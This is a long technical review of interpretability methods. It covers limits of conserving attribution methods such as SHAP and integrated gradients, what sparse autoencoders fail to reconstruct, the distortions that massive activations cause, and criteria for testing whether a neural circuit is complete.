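For example, let the input be x = 1 and the baseline 0. One model outputs x. The other outputs 3x up to x = 0.5 and 2 − x after that. Both output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so every conserving method gives x a score of 1 in both models. Yet a small increase in x from 1 raises the first model's output and lowers the second's. Since the user sees the same score, the probability p of rejecting the null is also the same. Specificity is at most 1 − p and sensitivity at most p, which gives the bound.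 The score can also change when the model's behavior around x = 1 does not. If the first model is altered only near zero so that it outputs −2 there, the score of x becomes 3.

Plain gradients distinguish the two original models because their values are 1 for one and −1 for the other. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that gradients can always show whether an output is sensitive to sufficiently small changes in an input. Conserving and linear methods can still do no better than guessing on that task.

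### Tests on trained networks

Training might never produce such awkward models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on eight standard datasets. Five held tables on wine, credit applications, chess positions, bacterial proteins and abalone. The other three held images of handwritten digits, clothing, and everyday objects and animals. For each dataset, they trained ten networks from different random starting points and chose 20 test examples. They then varied one input at a time by up to 10% of its range in each direction and recorded the true effect on the output.

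In the recourse task, the user judged whether increasing the input raised the output more than decreasing it did, answering yes if the attribution exceeded a threshold. In the spurious-feature task, the user judged whether changing the input moved the output more than in 80% of comparison cases, answering yes if the size of the attribution, ignoring its sign, exceeded a threshold. The researchers tried 40 thresholds for each task and compared the rates of true and false positives with those from guessing.

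SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every test. Integrated gradients generally worked better with a baseline of every input at its minimum than with one of zeros, but both versions often did no better than chance. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) and LIME (which fits a simple linear model to nearby outputs) use only the model's behaviour near the input. These three did much better than chance on some of the tabular datasets. On the images, all the methods were near chance.

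Methods that ignore conservation also failed on images, so those results aren't evidence against conservation in particular. The task may partly explain the failures, since the researchers tested individual pixels and a single pixel rarely matters much. The results on tabular data are more informative, because the researchers tested the methods on the same networks and questions, and the local methods sometimes succeeded where SHAP and integrated gradients did not.

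Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what to find out and then querying the model directly. Suppose a watermark covers ten pixels, and the question is whether changing them by 5% can move the output by more than 1%. If the output cannot change faster than the inputs do, about 20,000 runs of the model are enough to detect such sensitivity more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that change together, so this approach suits narrow questions.

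A later paper with a similar title, *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026), uses "complete" in a different sense, for a ranking that puts every pair of inputs in order. When two inputs are strongly correlated, retraining can reverse which of them a model relies on more, so a fixed ranking that orders the pair will be wrong for some of the retrained models. Reporting a tie avoids the problem. Tied scores can still sum to the output, so this result places no limit on conservation.

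### How much of the blame belongs to conservation?

The theorem from Bilodeau and colleagues describes the worst case. One pair of indistinguishable models is enough to establish the bound, and most models might be easier to interpret. They address this with an average-case result for the models axⁿ − x, where a comes from a standard normal distribution. For ax² − x at x = 1, with baseline values spread evenly between −1.5 and 1.5, the output is rising if a is above 0.5, but the attribution is positive only if a is above 4. The sign of the attribution is therefore wrong for about 31% of these models. These models are artificial, so the experiments are better evidence about trained networks.

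The choice of baseline also contributes to the problem. In the example with x = 1, moving the baseline from 0 to 0.9 changes the scores to +0.1 for the rising model and −0.1 for the falling one. These scores still satisfy conservation, and the applicant can now read the correct answer from them. But a baseline close to the input can also bring back the saturation problem. For the network 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, a baseline of 1.9 gives the only input a score of zero, because the output is 1 at both points.

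Whether that zero is a fault depends on the question. Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018), in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, distinguish attribution, which is how much of an output is due to an input or neuron, from influence, which is how sensitive the output is to it. Dhamdhere and colleagues had objected that influence measures sometimes give unintuitive results. Leino and colleagues replied that the objection assumes conservation, that they saw no reason to require conservation of a sensitivity measure, and that even cooperative game theory does not always require it. The game theorist Philip Straffin had compared two indices of power, only one of which satisfies conservation, and found that the right choice depends on how statistically independent the inputs are.

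Leino and colleagues' measure averages the gradient over a set of inputs the user chooses. For the rule 3x₁ + x₂, it gives 3 and 1 everywhere, information that the integrated gradients scores in Srinivas and Fleuret's example lack. The experiments by Leino and colleagues can't show how much giving up conservation helps, because they compared influence inside a network with integrated gradients on pixels. The researchers expected attribution and influence to be useful for different purposes. The impossibility results fit this view, since both arise when scores that account for a total must also measure sensitivity.

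Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, object that conservation restricts methods too much. Conservation and the rule that an input with no effect gets no credit together determine the scores for any model that uses a single input. Bilodeau and colleagues' construction relies on the same fact. If the method must also be linear and the model is smooth, the scores equal the gradient times the distance from the baseline, plus a remainder that is small when the model is nearly linear. Taimeskhanov and Garreau keep only the linearity requirement. One of their alternatives scores an input by fixing its value and averaging the output over all values of the others. Applied to the switches, this gives 0.5 each for AND and 1 each for OR, so it distinguishes the two models. But an input the model ignores gets the model's average output as its score instead of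 zero, so the method would be a poor test of whether a model relies on irrelevant cues.

Shapley values have a related problem under a stricter idea of relevance. In *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) call an input irrelevant if it belongs to none of the smallest sets of input values that guarantee a prediction whatever the remaining inputs are. One of their models has four switches and outputs 1 only if the fourth is on and exactly two of the first three are on. With all four on, the output is 0, and the first three switches guarantee this without the fourth. Measured against the average output over all 16 settings, the Shapley values are −0.12 for each of the first three switches and 0.17 for the irrelevant fourth, the largest in magnitude. The fourth also gets the largest value when the baseline is all four switches off, with 0.25 against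 about −0.08 for each of the others, so the choice of baseline is not the cause.

An earlier paper, *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), had raised the problem with examples from an exhaustive search of models with up to four switches. Huang and Marques-Silva then proved that examples like the one above exist for any larger number of inputs, but their proof doesn't show that such cases are common. For four switches, it guarantees about 250 models, out of a possible 65,536, in which an irrelevant input gets a nonzero score. The fourth switch does affect the model's average output, which doubles from 0.1875 to 0.375 when the switch is on. Shapley values include this effect, even though the switch makes no difference once the other three are on. They are a poor guide to which inputs would be enough to guarantee a prediction, but they aren't defined to identify those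 inputs.

### Keeping the interaction

Scoring groups of inputs separately can preserve both the interaction and the total. Kumar and colleagues describe one such method, the Shapley–Taylor interaction index, which scores sets of inputs up to a chosen size. With sets of up to two, the AND model's scores are 0 for A, 0 for B and 1 for the pair, while the OR model's are 1, 1 and −1. Both lists still sum to 1, but they now differ. Much of the loss in the original example therefore came from combining conservation with a limit of one score per input.

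Scoring sets of inputs makes the explanation longer. A thousand inputs form 499,500 pairs, and scoring pairs may not be enough. Suppose a model responds only when three switches are all on. If the index scores sets of up to three, each pair gets a score of zero, because two switches together do no more than they do separately. Only the score for all three shows the interaction, so a reader who stopped at the pairs would conclude that the switches act independently.

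Another option is to leave the gap in the total visible. *GRALIS* (Fanale, 2026) combines Shapley values with integrated gradients. Its contributions do not fully add up to the total, and it derives a formula for the gap instead of adjusting the scores to remove it. In the simplest version of the method, an interaction among d inputs receives 1/d of its true value, so the AND model's contributions sum to 0.5 and the OR model's to 1.5. At least in models this simple, the direction of the error shows whether the switches depend on each other or duplicate each other. In larger models, positive and negative interactions could cancel in the total.

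Kumar and colleagues instead keep the ordinary Shapley values and add a warning, the Shapley residual. For each input, they list how much it changes the output when it joins each possible set of other inputs. The residual is the difference between this list and the closest one that independent contributions could produce. If the input acts independently, the change is always the same and the residual is zero. They compare the models x₁ + x₂ + x₃ and x₁ + 2x₂x₃, where each input has a value of 1 and an average of zero. All the Shapley values are 1 in both models, although increasing x₂ has twice as much effect in the second as in the first. The residuals are all zero in the first model, but in the second they are nonzero only for x₂ and x₃, the two inputs that interact.

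In their experiments, Kumar and colleagues reduced each residual to its overall size, which shows that a score depends on other inputs but not always how. The residuals of the AND and OR models are equal in size and opposite in sign, so size alone would again fail to distinguish the two models. Exact calculation is practical only for up to about 20 to 30 inputs, because it involves every possible set of them. Kumar and colleagues had not tested whether warnings based on these sizes help people make better decisions.

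## What do sparse autoencoders leave out, and does leaving out less make them truer?

While attribution methods divide up a model's output, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) divides an activation into features that should add back up to it. No SAE for a large language model fully meets this requirement. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4. When they ran GPT-4 on the rebuilt activations instead of the real ones, it predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing power. The missing part could be noise or something the model relies on. It is also unclear whether an SAE that leaves out less has found the features the model computes with.

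### From activation to features and back

An SAE has two halves. The encoder reads an activation x and calculates one number for each feature, its strength. A sparsity rule sets most of these strengths to zero. The decoder then multiplies each remaining strength by its feature's direction and adds up the results:

z = σ(W_enc(x − b) + b_enc),  x̂ = W_dec z + b

Here σ is the sparsity rule, z is the list of strengths and x̂ is the rebuilt activation. The columns of W_dec are the feature directions, and b and b_enc are learned constants.

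Suppose activations have only two numbers, the constants are zero, and the SAE has four features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). To find each feature's strength, the encoder multiplies the matching entries of the activation and the feature's direction, then adds the products. The sparsity rule keeps only the largest strength. For the activation (3, 4), the strengths are 3, 4, 5 and 0, so the decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8), which equals (3, 4). For the activation (3, 1), the strengths are 3, 1, 2.6 and 1.8, so the decoder returns (3, 0) and loses the second number. Real SAEs work with hundreds or thousands of numbers per activation and often keep a few dozen features out of many thousands.

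Training adjusts the encoder and decoder on millions or billions of activations to make a loss as small as possible. An early and still common version is

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, called an L1 penalty, pushes strengths towards zero, and λ sets how hard it pushes. The penalty also weakens features that should stay on. If a single feature fits an activation perfectly at strength 5, the loss is (5 − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = 5 − λ/2. With λ = 1, the strength falls to 4.5 and the SAE's reconstruction is 10% too small. To avoid this shrinkage, Gao and colleagues used TopK, which keeps the k largest strengths and sets the others to zero. This fixes the number of active features in advance, and the loss is the reconstruction error alone.

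### Measuring what is missing

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) compares the average squared error with how much the activations vary around their mean x̄:

FVU = average of ‖x − x̂‖² / average of ‖x − x̄‖²

A perfect SAE has a fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) of 0, and one that always returned the mean would have an FVU of 1. Suppose a model produces the activations (10, 1), (10, −1), (−10, 1) and (−10, −1) equally often. Their mean is (0, 0), and each has a squared distance of 101 from it. An SAE that gets the first number right and always returns 0 for the second has a squared error of 1, so its FVU is 1/101. It explains 99% of the variance, but its output contains no information about the second number.

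How much this matters depends on how the model uses the second number. To find out, researchers replace the real activation with the rebuilt one, let the later layers run, and measure the rise in cross-entropy loss, which is lower when the model gives more probability to the token that actually comes next. Suppose the model in the example uses the second number to choose between two possible next words. With the real activations, it gives the correct word a probability of 1, so its loss is 0. The rebuilt activations lack the 1% of the variance that held all the information needed for this choice, so the model gives each word a probability of one half, and its loss rises to 0.69 nats (the natural logarithm of 2).

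Many papers convert the loss added by splicing in the SAE into a percentage by comparing it with the loss added by setting the activation to zero. If a model's loss is 2 nats normally, 2.5 with the SAE and 12 with zeros, the SAE recovers 95% of the loss. Zeroing the residual stream wrecks the model, so almost any reconstruction looks good in comparison. Gao and colleagues' GPT-4 SAE recovered 98.2% by this measure, which is why they preferred to express the added loss as lost training compute.

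### What the error contains

Adding features reduces the error, but Gao and colleagues found that the returns diminish towards a floor. For n features with k active at once, the FVU followed the formula

L(n, k) = A(k) n^(−α(k)) + B(k)

The first term shrinks as the SAE grows, but B(k) does not depend on n, so it sets a floor. Their fit puts this floor at about 20% of the variance with 32 active features and 18% with 128. They had not been sure a floor would exist, and suggested that activations may contain unstructured noise or kinds of structure that a sparse sum of directions cannot easily capture. The floor is extrapolated from the SAEs they trained, and *The Geometric Wall* (2026) notes that they established the formula at a single layer.

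If the error were harmless noise, it should do no more damage than other noise of the same size. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) describes a test of this that Wes Gurnee ran earlier that year. Gurnee moved activations by the same distance in random directions and found that SAE errors raised the model's loss more. The gap disappeared in follow-up work that instead moved activations along the difference between two real activations. An arbitrary direction in a space of thousands of dimensions probably has little effect on later layers, which would make SAE errors look harmful by comparison. On this reading, SAE errors lie in directions that affect later layers, but they are not unusually harmful.

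To predict the error, Engels and colleagues ran published SAEs on about 247,000 activations from each of several Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, then fitted a linear map from the activation to the SAE's error. On held-out activations, the map predicted between 15% and 72% of the error's variance, depending on the SAE, and about half overall. An SAE's error is linearly predictable when the SAE consistently neglects certain directions. In the example with four activations, the SAE always drops the second number, so a linear map can reproduce the whole error by copying that number. Engels and colleagues also checked that the real SAEs were not just rebuilding everything slightly too small, which would make their errors predictable too.

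Large SAEs also failed on the same tokens as small ones. Multiplying a small SAE's squared error on each token by a single constant gave a good prediction of a larger SAE's error. Scaling up therefore seems to reduce the error by about the same proportion on every token, instead of fixing the cases the smaller SAE handled worst.

From these trends, Engels and colleagues divided the error into absent features, linear error and nonlinear error. Absent features are those the model has but the SAE has not yet learned, and the error from them shrinks as the SAE grows. Linear error can be predicted from the activation by a linear map, but it would remain however many features the SAE had if the fitted trend continues. Nonlinear error is whatever that map cannot predict. In the middle layers they examined, it stayed roughly constant across SAEs of very different sizes with the same number of active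 features. In some other layers, it fell a little as the SAEs grew.

Even a large SAE can lack features for things the model knows. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) note in *Resurrecting the Salmon* that Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet can name every London borough, but an SAE with 34 million features had features for only about 60% of them. Nonlinear error is harder to interpret. Engels and colleagues trained separate SAEs on the linear and nonlinear parts of the error. The SAE for the nonlinear part left more variance unexplained (59% against 54%), and its features were about 5 percentage points less interpretable in an automated test. These differences are modest, but they are consistent with the nonlinear part containing fewer missing features. The nonlinear part still affects the model's performance, since restoring either part to the spliced activation reduced the loss roughly in proportion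 to the part's size. A better procedure for choosing which features to activate cut the total error by 3% to 5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged.

What an SAE omits also depends on the text it was trained on. O'Neill and colleagues trained SAEs only on medical questions and answers, about 50 million tokens, and compared them with Gemma Scope, a set of general-purpose SAEs for the same models. The medical SAEs explained 15% to 20% more variance, and a linear map could predict less of their remaining error. They learned features for infectious mononucleosis and the sense of taste, while the Gemma Scope features that fired on medical text included ones for the words "often" and "get". A general SAE's features must cover all subjects, and common words contribute most to the average error. O'Neill and colleagues also cite a case in which SAEs trained on ordinary web-style text had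 no features for a chat model's refusals, while SAEs trained on chats did. An investigator who trains an SAE on the wrong text could miss a behaviour even if the reported error is small.

### Good reconstructions from the wrong features

An SAE can reconstruct activations perfectly without explaining them. Gao and colleagues give the example of an SAE with unlimited features, only one of which is active at a time. It could assign a separate feature to every possible activation and reconstruct each one exactly, but it would be a lookup table with no structure. Practical SAEs are far from this extreme, so the question is how well low reconstruction error indicates true features at realistic sizes.

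In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four types of SAE on artificial activations whose true features they knew. Each activation was a list of 100 numbers, made by adding about 20 features from a set of 3,200. They gave each SAE the correct number of features and the correct sparsity. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three types explained about two thirds of the variance but recovered almost none of the features, and one of them, BatchTopK, found only 3 of the 3,200.

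Korznikov and colleagues then made some features much rarer than others, as they are in real text. All four types of SAE now explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7% to 9%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common. This follows from the loss, since a feature that appears once in 100,000 tokens adds very little to the average squared error. The artificial features occurred independently of one another, unlike those in a language model, so the percentages may not apply to language models. But the experiment shows that SAEs that explain the same share of the variance can differ greatly in how many true features they contain.

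Nobody has a list of the true features in real activations, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with ones whose training they had restricted, using the language model Gemma 2 2B. In one version, they fixed the decoder's directions at random values and trained only the rest of the SAE. In another, they let each direction move but kept its cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or higher. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.) The second version nearly matched ordinary SAEs. It explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for ordinary SAEs, and scored 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability and 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting known concepts. It did slightly better at editing facts, with 0.73 against 0.72.

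The constraint still leaves a direction room to move toward a true feature. A direction made of 0.8 parts random start and 0.6 parts true feature, with the two at right angles, satisfies the limit and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 to the true feature. Some of these near-random directions may therefore partly capture real features. SAEs with completely fixed directions did worse, explaining 58% of the variance in one comparison. But if the usual tests barely distinguish a freely trained SAE from one kept close to random directions, a good result on those tests is weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own features.

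Training an SAE to rebuild activations from few features also distorts the features. O'Neill and colleagues describe feature splitting, in which one concept splits into several narrower ones. An SAE with room for more features might replace its feature for dogs with separate ones for poodles, terriers and sheepdogs, because each narrower direction fits its own examples better. This reduces the reconstruction error, but the dictionary no longer has one feature for dogs in general.

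Feature absorption is harder to notice. Suppose a model represents both that a word begins with S and that it means a snake. An accurate SAE would need two active features for the word "snake". If the snake feature's direction also includes the S direction, the SAE can produce the same reconstruction with one feature, so the sparsity rule favours using one. The S feature then stays off for "snake" but works normally for most other S-words. Someone using it to detect S-words would miss "snake", and the reconstruction error would not show the gap.

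If the model determined the features, retraining an SAE from a different random start should produce the same ones. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* reports that in a small transformer trained on arithmetic, the reconstruction error stopped improving after 20 passes through the data. At that point, features from different runs agreed no better than random directions would. Agreement kept rising for more than 1,000 further passes, to 2.4 times the random level. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* describes the same pattern when computing power is limited. Researchers who stop training once the error levels off may therefore be interpreting features that depend more on the random start than on the model.

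### One direction that dominates the score

In many language models, a few activations have enormous values. Early MLPs write these values into a handful of dimensions at certain tokens, often the first, and attention heads use those tokens as sinks for excess attention. Delisle and Tan (2026) showed in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that these values undermine both variance explained and the ranking of features by importance, two common ways of evaluating SAEs. In the middle layers of the ten models they studied, between 70% and 99.9% of the variance lay along the first principal component (PC1), the direction in which the activations vary most.

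Let w be PC1's share of the variance, and call everything outside PC1 the content. Squared errors at right angles add up, so the total error is the error along PC1 plus the error in the content. Dividing by the total variance gives

FVU_total = w × FVU_PC1 + (1 − w) × FVU_content

SAEs rebuild PC1 almost exactly, and less than 0.3% of their total error lies along it. The first term is therefore close to zero, which leaves

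FVU_content ≈ FVU_total / (1 − w)

For the four activations (±10, ±1), w is 100/101 and 1/(1 − w) is 101. Multiplying the FVU of 1/101 by 101 gives 1, which is correct because the SAE lost all the content. For the language model Qwen-2.5-7B, w is 0.9989 and the factor is about 890. Delisle and Tan's SAEs explained 99.96% of that model's variance but left 33% of the content unexplained. The approximation was accurate to within 0.2% on every model they measured.

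The table gives their results for six of the models. The last two columns show how many of the 50 most important features recurred in another training run, first for ordinary SAEs and then for SAEs with Delisle and Tan's fix, which they call a bypass.

| Model | Variance along PC1 | Total variance unexplained | Content unexplained | Top 50 recurring, ordinary | Top 50 recurring, bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
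| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% | 5.5% | 73.0% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.86% | 22.7% | 6.0% | 92.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% | 39.5% | 94.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33.0% | 6.0% | 99.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 4.7% | 20.8% | 87.0% | 93.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 6.7% | 21.7% | 92.0% | 94.5% |

The Qwen SAEs are the best of the six by the usual measure, and the Gemma-2-9B SAEs are the worst. But the Qwen SAEs have the largest error outside PC1.

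To rank features by importance, Delisle and Tan set each one to zero in the reconstruction and measured how much the model's loss rose. They counted a feature as recurring if another run contained one with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In GPT-2, the most important features recurred less often than random ones, although they ought to be the easiest to find again. An average of 47 of the top 50 had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

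TopK can rebuild a single strong direction in infinitely many ways. Suppose an activation has a strength of 10 along PC1. One feature pointing along PC1 can rebuild it at strength 10. So can two features angled 60 degrees from PC1 on opposite sides, each at strength 10. Each contributes 5 along PC1, and their sideways contributions of +8.7 and −8.7 cancel. Both solutions have zero error. TopK limits only the number of active features, so it does not favor either one as long as both fit within the limit.

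Each training run therefore covers PC1 with its own set of leaning features, which Delisle and Tan call tiles. Removing one of the two tiles in the example leaves an uncancelled sideways push of 8.7 that was never in the activation. The model's loss then jumps, which makes the tile look important. To test this account, Delisle and Tan removed only the sideways part of each top-50 feature and left PC1 intact. In the four models for which they highlight the result, this reproduced 88% to 100% of the damage from removing the whole feature, so most of that damage came from a disturbance the ablation had created.

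An L1 penalty should discourage tiles, because the pair needs a total strength of 20 to do what one aligned feature does with 10. When Delisle and Tan added such a penalty to TopK on GPT-2, the share of top-50 features that recurred rose from 6.4% to 94.9%. Reconstruction and sparsity barely changed, with the content error going from 13.94% to 13.87% and the average number of active features from 64.0 to 63.5. Researchers had dropped the penalty because it shrinks features, but it had also been ruling out these arbitrary solutions.

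The bypass subtracts the PC1 component from each activation, trains the SAE on the rest, and adds the component back before the reconstruction goes into the model. The SAE's sparsity rule stays the same. In every model where important features had been less reproducible than average, at least 73% of the top 50 now recurred. The content error also fell, by 34% in Qwen-2.5-7B and by 1% to 5% in the other models, and splicing the SAE into Qwen-2.5-7B degraded the model 44% less. A likely reason is that ordinary SAEs had been using about 63 of their 64 active features to represent PC1 on tokens with massive activations. The bypass uses one extra number, but removing one feature to compensate preserved at least two thirds of the improvement in the four models where this was tested.

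Researchers with an existing SAE can get much of the bypass's benefit by excluding features that lean towards PC1 from the importance ranking. Delisle and Tan tried to switch a model's choice between "is" and "are" using highly ranked features. On Pythia-1.4B, they never succeeded with five features from the ordinary top 50, but succeeded 32% of the time with five from the filtered ranking and 38% with the bypass. The gains were much smaller on GPT-2 and Qwen-2.5-7B, and nothing worked on Pythia-160M.

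The problem does not affect every SAE. OpenAI's published SAEs for GPT-2 rescale each activation before encoding it, and their content error, measured after rescaling, is only 3% above their total error. The gap is similarly small in the Gemma Scope and Llama Scope collections, but in the newer Gemma Scope 2 the content error is about twice the total. The importance ranking also depends on the type of ablation. 83% of GPT-2's top 50 features recurred without any fix when Delisle and Tan replaced a feature's strength with other positive values it had taken, instead of zero. The bypass made little difference across whole dictionaries, where only 44% to 68% of features recurred. PC1 explains why the top of the ranking is unstable, but it does not explain most of the disagreement between runs.

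### Better reconstruction, same output

The bypass improved both the reconstruction and the features, but one can improve without the other. A transcoder, a relative of the SAE, predicts an MLP's output from its input, so it can replace the layer. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) compared transcoders with a much simpler substitute made from the MLP's own neurons. They kept the few dozen most active neurons for each token, set the others to zero and trained a linear map to correct the result. They measured the FVU and the KL divergence, which measures how much the substitution changes the model's next-token probabilities.

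The pruned neurons rebuilt the layer's output less accurately than the transcoders (higher FVU) but matched the model's predictions better (lower KL divergence). Shabalin and Piotrowski then added extra terms to the neuron version, including a direct connection from the layer's input. This lowered the FVU but did not improve the KL divergence. They conclude that some of what transcoders learn improves the reconstruction without being relevant to the model's behaviour.

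The comparison with transcoders is somewhat biased towards the neurons, because Shabalin and Piotrowski trained the linear map partly to reduce the KL divergence but used most of the transcoders as published. The comparison between versions of the neuron substitute does not have this bias, since they trained those versions in the same way. In that comparison, better reconstruction still brought no better match.

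Many transcoder features were near-copies of single neurons. In a transcoder for a layer two thirds of the way through Gemma 3 4B, these neuron features made up 9% of the dictionary but 64% of all feature activations. They also accounted for most of the agreement between the transcoder and the MLP on how a small change in each input would affect each output. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the whole transcoder scored about 0.3, as did the neuron features alone, while all the other features together scored about 0.05. The other features helped to reproduce the layer's outputs but contributed little to reproducing how those outputs change with the inputs.

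Shabalin and Piotrowski go further and suggest that neuron features, which align with the MLP's neurons, may be the only consistent structure that transcoders learn. Their results from repeated training support a weaker claim. Among features that recurred in a second run, the share of neuron features fell from 78% in a transcoder with 32,000 features to 48% in the largest, which had a million. About half of the largest transcoder's recurring features were therefore something else. Transcoders also captured specific concepts that single neurons did not. For 76% of 1,500 two-word phrases, the best-matching transcoder feature responded most strongly to text containing the phrase, while the best-matching neuron did so for almost none. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the original model represents such concepts as separate units.

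### Why researchers still require reconstruction

Reconstruction ties the features to the model. Without it, researchers could choose a thousand concepts in advance, find a direction that responds to each, and present a dictionary in which every entry makes sense. They couldn't tell whether the list covered 5% or 90% of what the activations contain, or whether the model used any of it. Readability cannot replace reconstruction as a test, because Korznikov and colleagues found features with clear descriptions, such as words for kindness or for future deadlines, in SAEs with random parts.

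In their experiments, reconstruction was better than concept detection at identifying completely random directions, although it did much less to distinguish learned directions from nearly random ones. Fixing the decoder's directions at random values reduced the variance explained from 85% to 58% in one type of SAE. In a comparable test of another type, single features detected known concepts with 70% accuracy whether the directions were random or learned.

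Lower error is also informative when researchers compare SAEs of the same kind. Gao and colleagues varied only the number of features and found that the loss added by splicing the reconstruction into the language model fell steadily with the reconstruction error. Larger SAEs were also generally better at isolating 61 known concepts, such as sentiment and language. The relationship is less dependable across different designs. Delisle and Tan report that on SAEBench, a standard set of tests, a better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction did not reliably improve concept detection, the separation of concepts or interpretability.

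One response is the end-to-end SAE, which learns to preserve the model's output probabilities instead of its activations. Gao and colleagues cite a 2024 proposal for it by Braun and others. Training an SAE this way puts more weight on information that affects the output and less on variance that later layers ignore. But if it is trained on the output alone, the rebuilt activation no longer has to resemble the real one, so the later layers could reach the right output from an activation that the model would never produce.

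## When does a circuit contain everything the model uses?

A circuit made of attention heads or neurons has no reconstruction error, because it consists of the model's own parts, but researchers may leave some of the relevant parts out. They usually test a circuit by ablating everything outside it and checking that the model can still do the task. A circuit can pass this test with half of the relevant parts missing. Wang and colleagues, who traced the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small to 26 attention heads, therefore required more of their circuit than passing this test.

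### Three criteria

Wang and colleagues use F for the average margin by which the right name's logit exceeds the wrong one's. F(M) is this margin for the full model, and F(C) is the margin when only the circuit C is left running. They also ablate sets K of components inside the circuit, writing M∖K for the model without K and C∖K for the circuit without K.

The circuit's faithfulness score comes from the gap |F(M) − F(C)|, which should be small. For completeness, the incompleteness score

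|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

should be small for every subset K of the circuit. If the circuit contains everything the model uses, damaging the same parts should hurt both equally. If the model copes better than the circuit, it has some other way to do the task. Minimality requires that every component v makes a difference in at least one situation, so there must be a set K of other circuit components for which

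|F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)|

is large.

When both switches in the OR model are on, a circuit containing only switch A still outputs 1 with B ablated to 0. The full model also outputs 1, so the circuit's faithfulness score is perfect. If K is switch A, the circuit without K is empty and outputs 0, but the model without K still has B and outputs 1. The incompleteness score is 1 because the circuit leaves out B, which is the backup for A.

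A circuit with both switches is the whole model, so its incompleteness score is 0 for every K. It is also minimal. Turning off A changes nothing while B is on, but lowers the output from 1 to 0 once B is in K.

Wang and colleagues could not check every subset K, because the circuit's 26 heads have 2²⁶ subsets, or about 67 million, and each one requires running both the damaged circuit and the damaged model on many sentences. They tried ten random subsets and several others, each containing all the heads with one job. The incompleteness scores were low, which suggested that the circuit was complete. They then built subsets one head at a time to find the highest score they could, and reached 3.09, close to the full model's margin of 3.56. The highest-scoring subsets mixed heads with different jobs, and they did not establish what the circuit was missing.

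Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler circuit without the backup heads or the heads that make the right name less likely. Its gap from the full model was 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the fuller circuit, so it scored better on faithfulness despite being less complete. Testing random subsets was enough to show that it was incomplete. But when they searched for the worst subsets, the two circuits did about equally badly.

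### A cheaper test

Marks and others proposed a simpler measure, which ablates the whole circuit inside the full model and asks how much performance survives. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, calculate it as

surviving share = [F(M∖C) − F(∅)] / [F(M) − F(∅)]

where F(∅) is the result with every component ablated. The best value is 0. Apart from the scaling, this is the incompleteness score for a single subset, the one in which K is the entire circuit. Chen and colleagues use a similar removal test because sampling too few subsets can give unreliable results.

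The table applies the tests to several small circuits. All switches start on, and ablating a switch turns it off. The last model outputs 1 if A and B are both on or if X and Y are both on.

| Model | Circuit | Output of the circuit alone | Output after removing the circuit | Highest incompleteness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| OR | A, B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| AND | A | 0 | 0 | 1 |
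| AND | A, B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (A and B) or (X and Y) | A, B, X | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Removing the circuit reveals the missing backup in the OR model but not the missing switch in the AND model, because removing either AND switch brings the output to 0. Running the circuit alone reveals the missing switch but not the missing backup, so the two tests together detect both omissions.

Even used together, the two tests can miss part of a circuit, as the last row shows. The circuit with A, B and X produces the right output alone, and removing it leaves only Y, which can do nothing without X. Both tests therefore suggest that the circuit is complete, although it lacks Y. Ablating only A in both the model and the circuit reveals the problem, because the model can still use X and Y while the circuit has only B and X. Good results on the two quick tests are therefore weaker evidence of completeness than a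 low incompleteness score for every subset.

### Why models have backups

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads while checking whether they had missed any name-copying heads. They ablated the three they knew about and were surprised that this barely lowered the margin. They then identified the eight heads that now had the greatest direct influence on the answer and looked at what those heads did in the intact model. Four resembled the regular copying heads, two copied both names equally, and two mostly copied the wrong name.

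Researchers call this compensation self-repair. Wang and colleagues suggest, without having tested it, that it comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so favors models that can work without them. They add that training is unlikely to produce exact duplicates, but components with different jobs across ordinary text may overlap on one narrow task. For example, a head that tracks the subjects of clauses and one that copies names might both be useful in sentences about Mary and John.

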